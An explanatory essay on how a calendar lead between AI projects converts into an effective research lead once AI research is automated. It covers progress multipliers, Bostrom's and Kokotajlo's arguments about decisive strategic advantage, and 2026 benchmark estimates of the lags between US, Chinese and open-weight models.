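# Calendar lead and effective research lead when AI research is automated

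## What a lead in AI is, and why automated research changes its value

A lead in AI is the distance between the most advanced AI project (the leader) and the nearest project behind it (the follower), whether these are companies or countries. People usually state the distance in time. If the follower will need three months to reach the leader's current level, the leader has a calendar lead of three months. While people do the research, a lead of that size gives the leader a somewhat better product for a few months. The same lead may matter a good deal more once AI systems do the research that produces better AI.

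Suppose two companies are three months apart, each about to hand its research to AI systems. The leader does so on 1 January, and its research then runs ten times as fast as before. By 1 April, when the follower does the same, the leader has made thirty months of progress at the old pace. The follower speeds up just as much and covers the same ground by 1 July, so by the calendar it is still three months behind. But from April onward, the leader's systems stay thirty months ahead, measured at the old pace.

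Those two and a half years are the effective research lead, which is the progress separating the projects, measured in years at the pace before automation. The ten is the progress multiplier, or how many times faster AI progress is than it was before automation. This example simply assumes that the multiplier is ten, that it stays at ten, and that the follower copies nothing. Most disagreement about leads in AI is about how large the multiplier would be, how it would change over time, and how much the follower could copy.

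### How AI progress is made

AI progress comes from hardware and from software. The research group Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), describes the hardware route as using more computing power, or "compute", with much the same methods. A company can spend more on chips, or chip designers can make better ones. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly babble. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

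Software is nearly everything else: the structure of the model, the algorithm that trains it, the data, and the "scaffolding" of extra programs that lets a model use tools or work through a long task. Researchers usually measure software progress by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen. For image recognition, the compute needed for training fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, Forethought cites an estimate that it halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is a little under threefold a year. A newer estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is about ninefold a year for models at the frontier of algorithmic quality, with a range from three to forty. So nobody knows this rate precisely. The method also misses software improvements that let AI do things no earlier system could do with any amount of compute.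 Forethought suspects these have mattered more than the efficiency gains.

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A company that doubles its chips and halves the compute its methods need has four times the effective compute. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that physical training compute had been growing about 4.5-fold a year and the efficiency of training algorithms about threefold, so effective training compute had been growing more than tenfold a year. Improvements added after the main training run contribute perhaps another threefold a year.

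A single figure for algorithmic progress can mislead when two projects differ in size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimate of 22,000-fold efficiency gains over a decade with the gains for small training runs, which could be as low as twentyfold for the smallest. The same ideas therefore help a project with large computers much more. Two projects with identical software but unequal computing power may be further apart than a comparison of their algorithms would suggest.

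Which compute is counted also matters. A company uses its chips to train models, run experiments, and run trained models, which is called inference. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts only inference compute and measures its effective amount in researcher-equivalents. This makes sense once AI does research, because inference compute then determines how much research labor a company has. If a company's chips can run the equivalent of 10,000 researchers and its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run the equivalent of 20,000.

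### What full automation means

Improving chips and algorithms takes research effort, meaning researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to divide this work into phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the results. AI systems already do much of the work in the middle phases. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase.

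People still make most of the decisions in AI research. Very little of what OpenAI's agents produce is high-level planning, and Anthropic describes judgement in choosing goals as what separates today's AI from a system that could design its own successor. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI systems can do all the work of a company's human AI researchers. Forethought describes such systems as able to stand in for any remote research worker at a company advancing the state of the art. Work left to people limits how much research can speed up. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest instantly, research goes only ten times as fast, however many AI systems the company runs. OpenAI expects a similar effect on the way to full automation, with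 the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort and becoming the bottlenecks.

Once that last tenth is automated, the supply of researchers depends on chips and software, and it can grow much faster than a human workforce. Forethought estimates that global human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. It estimates that the population of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year, because the efficiency of running models improves tenfold a year and the number of chips available to run them grows 2.5-fold. These trends are from early 2025 and may not hold. Experiments also need compute, so 25 times as many researchers may not make 25 times as much progress.

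### The feedback loop

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He also guessed that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which broadly fits today's large neural networks.

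Good's argument moves quickly from "could design a better machine" to "explosion". Yudkowsky opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph and notes that many people have questioned it. The main difficulty is that ideas get harder to find. AI researchers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data, and each of those gains is available only once. As Tadepalli explains, every further improvement therefore takes more research effort than the one before. Better AI supplies more effort, but whether it supplies enough is an empirical question that Good's reasoning cannot settle.

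A "software intelligence explosion" is accelerating progress driven by AI improving AI software, without more hardware. The term grew out of a reply to sceptics, who used to argue that chips take years to design and factories take years to build. In Forethought's version, AI systems replace the human researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better software yields better AI researchers, who then improve the software again. The fixed stock of chips still limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. Forethought thinks there are plausible ways around both obstacles, since more efficient algorithms also mean that experiments and training runs need less compute.

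Progress can be fast without accelerating. If full automation makes research ten times as fast and the speed then stays constant, the change is enormous but is not an explosion. Tadepalli's definition requires the growth rate to keep rising as the technology improves, with compute and human labour held constant, which excludes a temporary spurt. A leader benefits from a head start in both cases. With a steady multiplier, the effective research lead jumps and then holds, as it did for the two companies above. Under continuing acceleration, the lead keeps growing (the growth equations make this exact).

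### Bostrom's comparison of lag and transition

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project could get so far ahead of its competitors that it could dictate the future. He began by comparing how long the transition from human-level AI to strong superintelligence would take with the usual lag between competing projects.

For the lag, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers of the twentieth century treated as strategically important.

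| Technology | Approximate gap between the leader and the nearest follower |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

Lags of a few months to a few years look typical. If the transition takes hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, possibly with none far ahead. For a transition of intermediate length, either outcome is possible.

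Bostrom pointed out that two projects can be in the transition at the same time and still end up very far apart in capability. Suppose the transition takes a year and the leader starts six months early. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI reaches a "crossover", after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. It reaches strong superintelligence three months later. At that point the follower is only six months in and still three months short of its own crossover. The calendar lead is still six months, but the gap in capability has grown because the leader has already made the rapid progress that follows the crossover. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a hill, where the distance between them grows as the one in front goes over the top.

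Bostrom thought that this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, the chapter's term for a superiority in technology and other areas great enough to make "complete world domination" possible. The term refers only to ability. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* says that a faction has the advantage roughly when it has the capability to take over the world. A faction with that capability might not use it. Bostrom's example is the United States, which may have been able to dominate the world between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, but did not try to.

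The definition also doesn't specify how large the lead must be. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* argues that a fairly small lead could be enough if it is in the right area, such as biological weapons, where attack may be easier than defence.

### Why people disagree about small leads

Some people think a small lead will obviously become enormous, because the leader gets fast automated researchers first and works at the new speed for its whole head start. If progress is accelerating, the leader is also always progressing faster than the follower. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes a scenario in which people go to bed with China six months ahead of the United States and wake up to find that China has fusion, nanotechnology and starships. The post's author is fairly sceptical, because compute is so often the limit in current AI. If superintelligence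 also brings a decisive economic and military advantage, as Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* asserts, a lead of a few months could determine who holds power.

Other people find it just as obvious that small leads stay small, because everyone speeds up. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* sets out their case before arguing against it. They argue that sudden jumps in technology are rare, and that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. On this view, AI will look more like the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth across many projects that trade with and steal from each other, and coalitions forming against whoever is ahead.

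KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, argued that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave a team with a billion-dollar budget with a modest fraction of world output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could be decisive, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such fast change.

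In the example of the two companies, both sides are partly right. The follower speeds up and never falls more than three months behind, but the leader has systems that the follower would have needed another two and a half years to build at the old pace. Which fact matters more depends on how large the multiplier is, whether it is still rising when the follower reaches the same point, how much the follower can copy, and whether three months is long enough for the leader to do anything irreversible.

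Calculating a lead starts with choosing a unit, measuring how many months apart the projects are, and estimating how much automation speeds up research. A growth model then shows whether the gap widens or narrows, and the result needs correcting for unequal computing power and for whatever the follower gets from the leader. The corrected lead is the one to compare with a decisive strategic advantage, and the one a leader would be using up if it paused.

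## Choosing the unit: months behind or years of progress behind

In the example of the two companies, a calendar lead of three months was also an effective research lead of two and a half years. It's easy to switch from one measure to the other partway through an argument. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, did this in 2019, noticed later, and published a correction. The corrected argument leads to the rule for converting one kind of lead into the other.

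### An argument from the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo's essay, which AI Impacts published in September 2019, starts from Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". People who cited Christiano took this to mean that many projects would grow at once and none would dominate. Kokotajlo accepted the slogan but disagreed with that conclusion, and put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30% or more.

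Kokotajlo began by applying chess's Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, to countries at war. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would stand about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, roughly in the sense that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. He concluded that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. None did, because there were always a few powers near the front.

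These are guesses, and Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. They also leave out supply problems, such as the trouble an army sent back from 1939 would have finding enough fuel for its tanks in 1910. But the rest of the argument depends only on the rough idea that 30 years was a very large lead.

Thirty years of progress would take three years if progress were ten times faster, and 0.3 years (less than four months) if it were a hundred times faster. So a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Leads of that size don't seem rare. Kokotajlo thought that a gap of about a year between the best project and the second best was normal in technology, especially for the few projects with enormous funding.

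The leader then has to keep its lead for a few years, which means keeping secrets and paying its bills. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because the people and institutions involved would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The AI company DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing something like a billion dollars a year for its parent company. A leading project might run at such a loss for five years without selling anything that gave away its methods. England's failure to keep its early industrial technology at home is evidence against this view, but Kokotajlo answered that a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project does.

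Kokotajlo used a toy model to answer an objection he often heard, that one project can't invent more than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish or hoard them, and each can use its own hoard plus everything anyone has published. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if the others together discover far more. The leader adds to its hoard slightly faster than the runner-up does, so the gap between them widens.

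The others could still unite and shut the leader out of their research. Trade has some of the same effect without any coordination, since a leader that refuses to sell its technology has less income to spend on improving it. Kokotajlo thought a coalition would be harder to form around AI research than around trade, because AI progress depends more on rare, talented people talking to each other. That argument is less convincing now than it was in 2019, because so much of the progress now comes from compute.

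### Ideas and clock time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument because it had mixed up two ways of measuring a lead. One is to count ideas, so that a project with 100 hoarded ideas is 90 ahead of a project with 10. The other is the calendar lead, which is how long the follower will need to have as many ideas as the leader has now.

The original argument depended on a calendar lead of 0.3 to 3 years after progress had sped up. Kokotajlo pointed to leads of that length today and assumed they would be just as long after the speed-up. But if everyone discovers ideas ten times as fast, a project would need to hoard thirty years' worth of ideas at today's pace, instead of three, to be three years ahead.

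Whether the leader can build up the extra ideas depends on where the speed-up comes from. Suppose every project hoards everything it discovers. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating on the ramp to a highway, one of them three seconds behind the other. The distance between the cars grows, because the front car is always going faster. But the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. The same thing happens to two projects whose stock of ideas doubles every year, if the follower starts one year behind:

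| | Leader's ideas | Follower's ideas | Gap in ideas | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1 year |
| After one year | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1 year |
| After two years | 400 | 200 | 200 | 1 year |
| After three years | 800 | 400 | 400 | 1 year |

Now suppose that the leader's own researchers produce only 10% of its new ideas and the other 90% are public. In Kokotajlo's car analogy, a strong wind pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the front car's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks dramatically.

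Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rest of the world publishes 90 ideas a year, the leader discovers another 10 in secret, and the follower discovers 9. If the leader is 300 ideas ahead and the follower gains 99 a year, the calendar lead is about three years. Then all research becomes ten times as fast. A year later the leader is 310 ideas ahead, but the follower is gaining 990 a year, so the calendar lead has fallen to less than four months even though the lead in ideas has grown.

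The effect of automation on a lead depends on whether each project speeds up when it reaches a certain level or all projects speed up on the same date. Suppose a company has a three-month lead and automated researchers make research ten times faster. If each company has to build its own automated researchers, the follower stays three months behind, but the effective lead grows to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. If both can rent the same automated researchers on the same day, the leader stays ahead by only three months of progress at the old pace, which the follower can now make in about nine days. Real projects will probably fall somewhere in between, since AI companies sell access to some of their models and keep others to themselves.

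After the correction, Kokotajlo concluded nearly the opposite, that the more widely progress is spread across projects, the harder it is for anyone to get a decisive lead. If the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through the speed-up is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead would have been in the twentieth century. One commenter on the review thought Kokotajlo was conceding too much, since the mistake changes how large a margin the leader needs but doesn't rule out a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive advantage was still possible.

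He also still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if progress were 10 to 100 times faster, and that leads of this size are reasonably common today, though he hadn't investigated either premise in detail. He gave up the claim that the leader would probably hold such a lead for several years, but thought uneven progress could still make it true. He guessed that one company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably be enough. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but didn't think a company could.

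Another commenter asked whether the ability to take over the world would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". The commenter seems to be right, at least about Kokotajlo's own argument. A three-year lead at ten times the pace and a thirty-year lead at the old pace share only the amount of progress in them, so if both are decisive, the amount of progress must be what counts. To confirm this, Kokotajlo wanted data showing that the lead needed for dominance had shortened as fast as the output of ideas had risen, but he didn't have any.

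Calendar time still matters because an advantage takes time to use. A country whose weapon designs are 30 years of progress ahead may not be able to build many of the weapons if everyone else will have the same designs in nine days.

### The conversion rule

When the follower is on the same path as the leader, the rule is simple:

**effective research lead = calendar lead × the leader's average progress multiplier**

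At a multiplier of 4, a leader that is three months ahead has an effective lead of 12 months, or one year. At a multiplier of 10 it has 30 months, as in the example of the two companies. The average covers the period from the day when the leader was where the follower is now until today. If the multiplier changed during that period, the exact version is an integral:

E = ∫ m(t) dt, from t = now − L to t = now

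E is the effective lead, L is the calendar lead, and m(t) is the leader's multiplier at time t. In practice, E is the sum of the progress made in each month of the lead. A leader whose multiplier was 4 in the first month, 8 in the second and 18 in the third made 4 + 8 + 18 = 30 months of progress, the same as with a constant multiplier of 10.

The follower does not need 30 months to cover this ground. If it is on the same path, it will also run at 4, then 8, then 18, and it will reach the leader's present level in three months. (The leader will have moved on by then.)

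The follower may have fewer chips than the leader, or it may be able to buy tools that the leader had to build. The follower may then need a different amount of time to make the same progress, so each company's time has to be multiplied by that company's own multiplier. In the case where both companies rent the same automated researchers, the leader built up its advantage in three months at a multiplier of 1, and the follower will cover it in nine days at a multiplier of 10. Both calculations give three months of progress. Multiplying the leader's three months by the follower's multiplier of 10 wrongly gives two and a half years.

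### What counts as a year of progress

The rule gives an answer in years of progress at the old pace, and people define that pace differently. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI systems, defined it by growth in effective compute. It asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. That would triple the pace of all AI progress, so a year of progress at the old pace would take four months. A leader four months ahead would then have an effective lead of one year.

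Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) uses a similar measure. With effective compute growing about tenfold a year, three years of progress is a 1,000-fold increase. An effective lead of two and a half years is then a gap of about 300-fold in effective compute.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in 2025, uses a different baseline. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Both rates are measured from the same starting point, so if the remaining ideas are hard to find, people working without AI would also be slow, and a large multiplier can coincide with modest progress.

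In an example from the scenario, the cost of training a model like GPT-4 halves every year until automation multiplies the pace of progress by 100. The cost then halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times before the methods reach their limits. A three-month lead would be worth 25 years of progress at the old pace if improvements continued throughout, but the leader would run out of them after 18 to 37 days, so the lead can't be worth more than 5 to 10 years.

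Some of the largest figures in this literature are in the kind of years *AI 2027* uses. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how long people would need, without help from AI, to get from an AI that is vastly better than the best human researchers to one that is vastly better than the best humans at everything. Their median is 95 years, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million years. They hold hardware and the number of researchers fixed, but both were growing in the years before 2024, so 95 of these years may contain much less progress than 95 repeats of 2023.

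### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The multiplier at the end of a period of acceleration is the most striking number and the easiest to misuse. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the multiplier at 25 when AI can do the work of the best human researchers much faster and in many copies, and at 250 when it is vastly better than any of them. In *AI 2027* the leading company gets from the first milestone to the second in about three months. Suppose it has just reached the second, and a follower on the same path has just reached the first. Three months at 250 would be more than 60 years of progress, but that overstates the lead because the leader's multiplier was only 25 when those months began.

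But the leader's multiplier reached 250 only at the end. If the multiplier rose by the same percentage every day, its average was about 98, and the effective lead is about 24 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate of how long people would take to make the same progress is 19 years, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. Their simulation also raises the multiplier gradually between milestones.

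The average multiplier has to cover only the months of the lead. Forethought estimates a chance of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress at least three years of progress into one year, and about 40% that it would compress them into four months. Three years of progress in one year is an average multiplier of 3, and three years in four months is an average of 9. Converting a four-month lead with the yearly average could therefore badly understate or overstate the lead in years of progress, depending on whether it falls in the fastest part of the explosion.

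Confusing software progress with all AI progress usually throws an estimate off by a factor of about two. Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more compute, so six years of software progress amounts to three years of AI progress. If automated researchers make software progress ten times as fast while compute stays fixed, AI progress as a whole is only five times as fast. A three-month lead then equals 30 months of software progress but 15 months of AI progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the lead equals 16.5 months of AI progress.

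*AI 2027* uses software multipliers, which count only improved algorithms. It estimates that improved algorithms account for about half of AI progress. METR's threefold acceleration also includes compute, so a software multiplier of 3 would be a smaller change than the one METR asked about, unless compute also began to grow faster.

It is also easy to count the speed-up twice. Three months of work at ten times the old pace equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Someone might then multiply by ten again, because the leader is still working ten times as fast, and get 25 years, but the two and a half years already include the speed-up.

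Kokotajlo's 30-year threshold makes it possible to count the speedup twice in a less obvious way. With a tenfold speedup, one can convert a three-month lead into two and a half years of progress and compare it with 30 years, or keep the lead at three months and convert the threshold to three calendar years. Either way, the leader has a twelfth of the lead it needs. Converting both gives two and a half years against three, which wrongly makes the leader look almost unbeatable.

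The overall research speedup already includes the speed of the AI workers, so their speed is not a separate factor either. At one point in *AI 2027*, the leading company has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. Even with these workers, its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, partly because coding is just one part of research.

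The help that researchers already get from AI can also be counted twice. Forethought measures its speed-ups against the pace of research from 2020 to 2024. If AI already makes a company's research 1.5 times as fast as that baseline, and full automation will make it eight times as fast as the baseline, the further speed-up from today is a factor of about 5.3. Multiplying today's pace by eight would overstate the result by half.

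The rule can be used to check published numbers. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo imagined a lead that narrows to six months and wrote that this would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the pace, six months is 5 to 50 years. His range requires a multiplier of 30 to 300, three times the one in the slogan.

He returned to the comparison in August 2025, in the comments on the Forethought post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He wrote that if things in general were going 100 times faster, a six-month lead should correspond to a 50-year lead in military technology. His arithmetic is right this time. The post's author equated the same six months with about six orders of magnitude of effective compute in an explosion like the one in *AI 2027*. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, that is six years of AI progress in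 six months, or an average speedup of 12 times.

Six years and 50 years could both be correct, because they measure different things. Much better AI might speed up weapons research by more than it speeds up AI research, or by much less if weapons need years of physical testing. The conversion rule gives the lead only in the kind of progress the multiplier describes, so it can't be used to tell which of these is true.

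## Measuring how many months apart the projects are

The conversion rule requires a calendar lead, which is the number of months between the leader and the follower reaching the same level of ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated this lead for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026. On CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, so CAISI put it eight months behind the best US models.

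Those eight months also turned out to be OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's lead today is harder to know, because nobody can observe how long DeepSeek will take to reach OpenAI's present level until it gets there. Published figures instead measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The conversion rule uses this measure because it adds up the leader's progress since then. The measure is a weaker guide to how long the leader will stay ahead, since the follower may catch up faster than it did last time.

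People also count the months differently. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts from the first day any closed model reached the follower's score. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the best model was not significantly better than the follower. Suppose the leader releases a model in January that scores 100 and another in May that scores 110, and the follower reaches 100 in June. The follower is five months behind by the first rule and about one month behind by the second. The first is closer to a calendar lead, because the leader presumably kept improving between its two releases.

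### Choosing what to compare

The simplest way to measure the gap is to compare scores on a single benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, but the result depends on which benchmark is used. On a science benchmark that CAISI used, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months earlier in February 2026, scored 72%. On an abstract reasoning test, DeepSeek V4 scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

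A combined index averages out some of this. CAISI borrows its method from school exams, where a statistical model works out how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Here the AI models are the students. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI fitted this to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then put the models' abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a task, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

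Each of those scores has a 95% error range of 28 points either way. The best US models improved by about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month, so an error of 28 points equals only about two weeks of progress. But the method assumes that ability is a single number, which is doubtful for a model that is strong in science and weak at hacking. The choice of tests can change the estimated gap by months.

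METR's time horizon is closer to the work of AI research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. But the measurements are very noisy for the best models, which solve nearly everything in the test set. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, that range covers almost 11 months of progress.

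Changing the test tasks also changes the measured gaps between models. When METR enlarged its test set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. That alone moved the two models about six weeks closer together. METR also warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on this set, and it had no figure for some important models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that take people much longer, and some that are more open-ended, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

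Effective compute would be the most convenient measure. If it grows tenfold a year, a project with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is a year behind. But outsiders can only guess at it, because companies keep their software methods secret. Training compute alone is a poor substitute. By Epoch's estimates, which it calls speculative, xAI used nearly eight times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower on Epoch's index.

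The last choice is which date to use. Epoch says OpenAI's o3 was published in December 2024 and the version it tested was released on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. A company's internal completion date would be better than either, but outsiders rarely know it.

### One model, five answers

GLM-5.2 shows how much these choices matter. The Chinese company Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights) and run it. Z.ai said its coding ability was somewhere between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, tested only its hacking skills, on narrow tasks and on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that take many steps to attack. These are the lags, using Epoch's release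 dates:

| Yardstick | Closest earlier US model | Its release date | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding comparison | Claude Opus 4.7 or later | 16 April 2026 or later | 2 months at most |
| Artificial Analysis index, as yaroslavvb calculates it | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's overall index | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
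| UK AISI's cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag on the same day range from two months to nearly seven. The smallest comes from a comparison by its developer, Z.ai, and is the least trustworthy. CAISI kept its own software test private, so Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 on it. On that test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than either model Z.ai had named.

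All five figures use release dates, so they misstate the gap between finished models if one developer waits longer than the other before releasing. If OpenAI had finished GPT-5.2 three months before releasing it, and Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 as soon as it was ready, CAISI's six-month gap would really be nine months. If Z.ai had also waited three months, the gap would still be six.

### The gaps in 2026

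The gap between the top US companies is within the error ranges. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 on 5 March, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 on 16 April. These scores and dates would put Anthropic six weeks behind OpenAI and eight weeks behind Google. But the true order could easily be different, because Epoch's error range for GPT-5.4 alone runs from 153.4 to 164.0, and Anthropic had already reached 155.3 with Opus 4.6 in early February.

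CAISI's tests don't settle the question either. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both date from April 2026. Mythos Preview scored well ahead at writing exploits, or programs that take advantage of a security flaw, with 57% against 41%, and was somewhat ahead on software engineering. GPT-5.5 did better on a set of hacking puzzles and on graduate-level science questions. All of these models have newer successors, so the six weeks indicates the usual size of the gap, not its present size.

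The gap between the United States and China is clearer. By Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has varied over time from four months to 14. CAISI's two evaluations fall on either side of Epoch's average, at eight months for DeepSeek V4 and about six for GLM-5.2. In more recent commentary, Dan Wang put the US lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), and Ahmed (2026) wrote of up to nine in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

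Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, may well be close to the frontier in one skill and far behind it in another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that it had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a large gap in hacking. In tests on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of exploit. The best US models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best US models completed 28.5. Kimi K3's overall cyber score has a wide error range because it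 comes from a single benchmark, but the difference is too big to be an accident of scoring.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called that the lowest on record, even though Stanford's figure was lower. A percentage doesn't measure how many months apart the projects are, because it depends on where the scale starts and how quickly scores are rising. On Epoch's index, the gap between open and closed models this spring was about 5% of GPT-5.5's score, which Epoch calculated was equivalent to four to six months.

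That calculation is the most carefully documented of the lag estimates. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent day when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for noise in the scores, Epoch redrew the benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the index each time. Epoch counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the redraws. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to have the higher score outright. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11.

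The 5% rule favors the follower, so six months seems the better figure for a calendar lead. The 8-point difference also suggests this, since Epoch compares it to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Estimates for particular skills are longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the open-weight lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. A month earlier, Epoch found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

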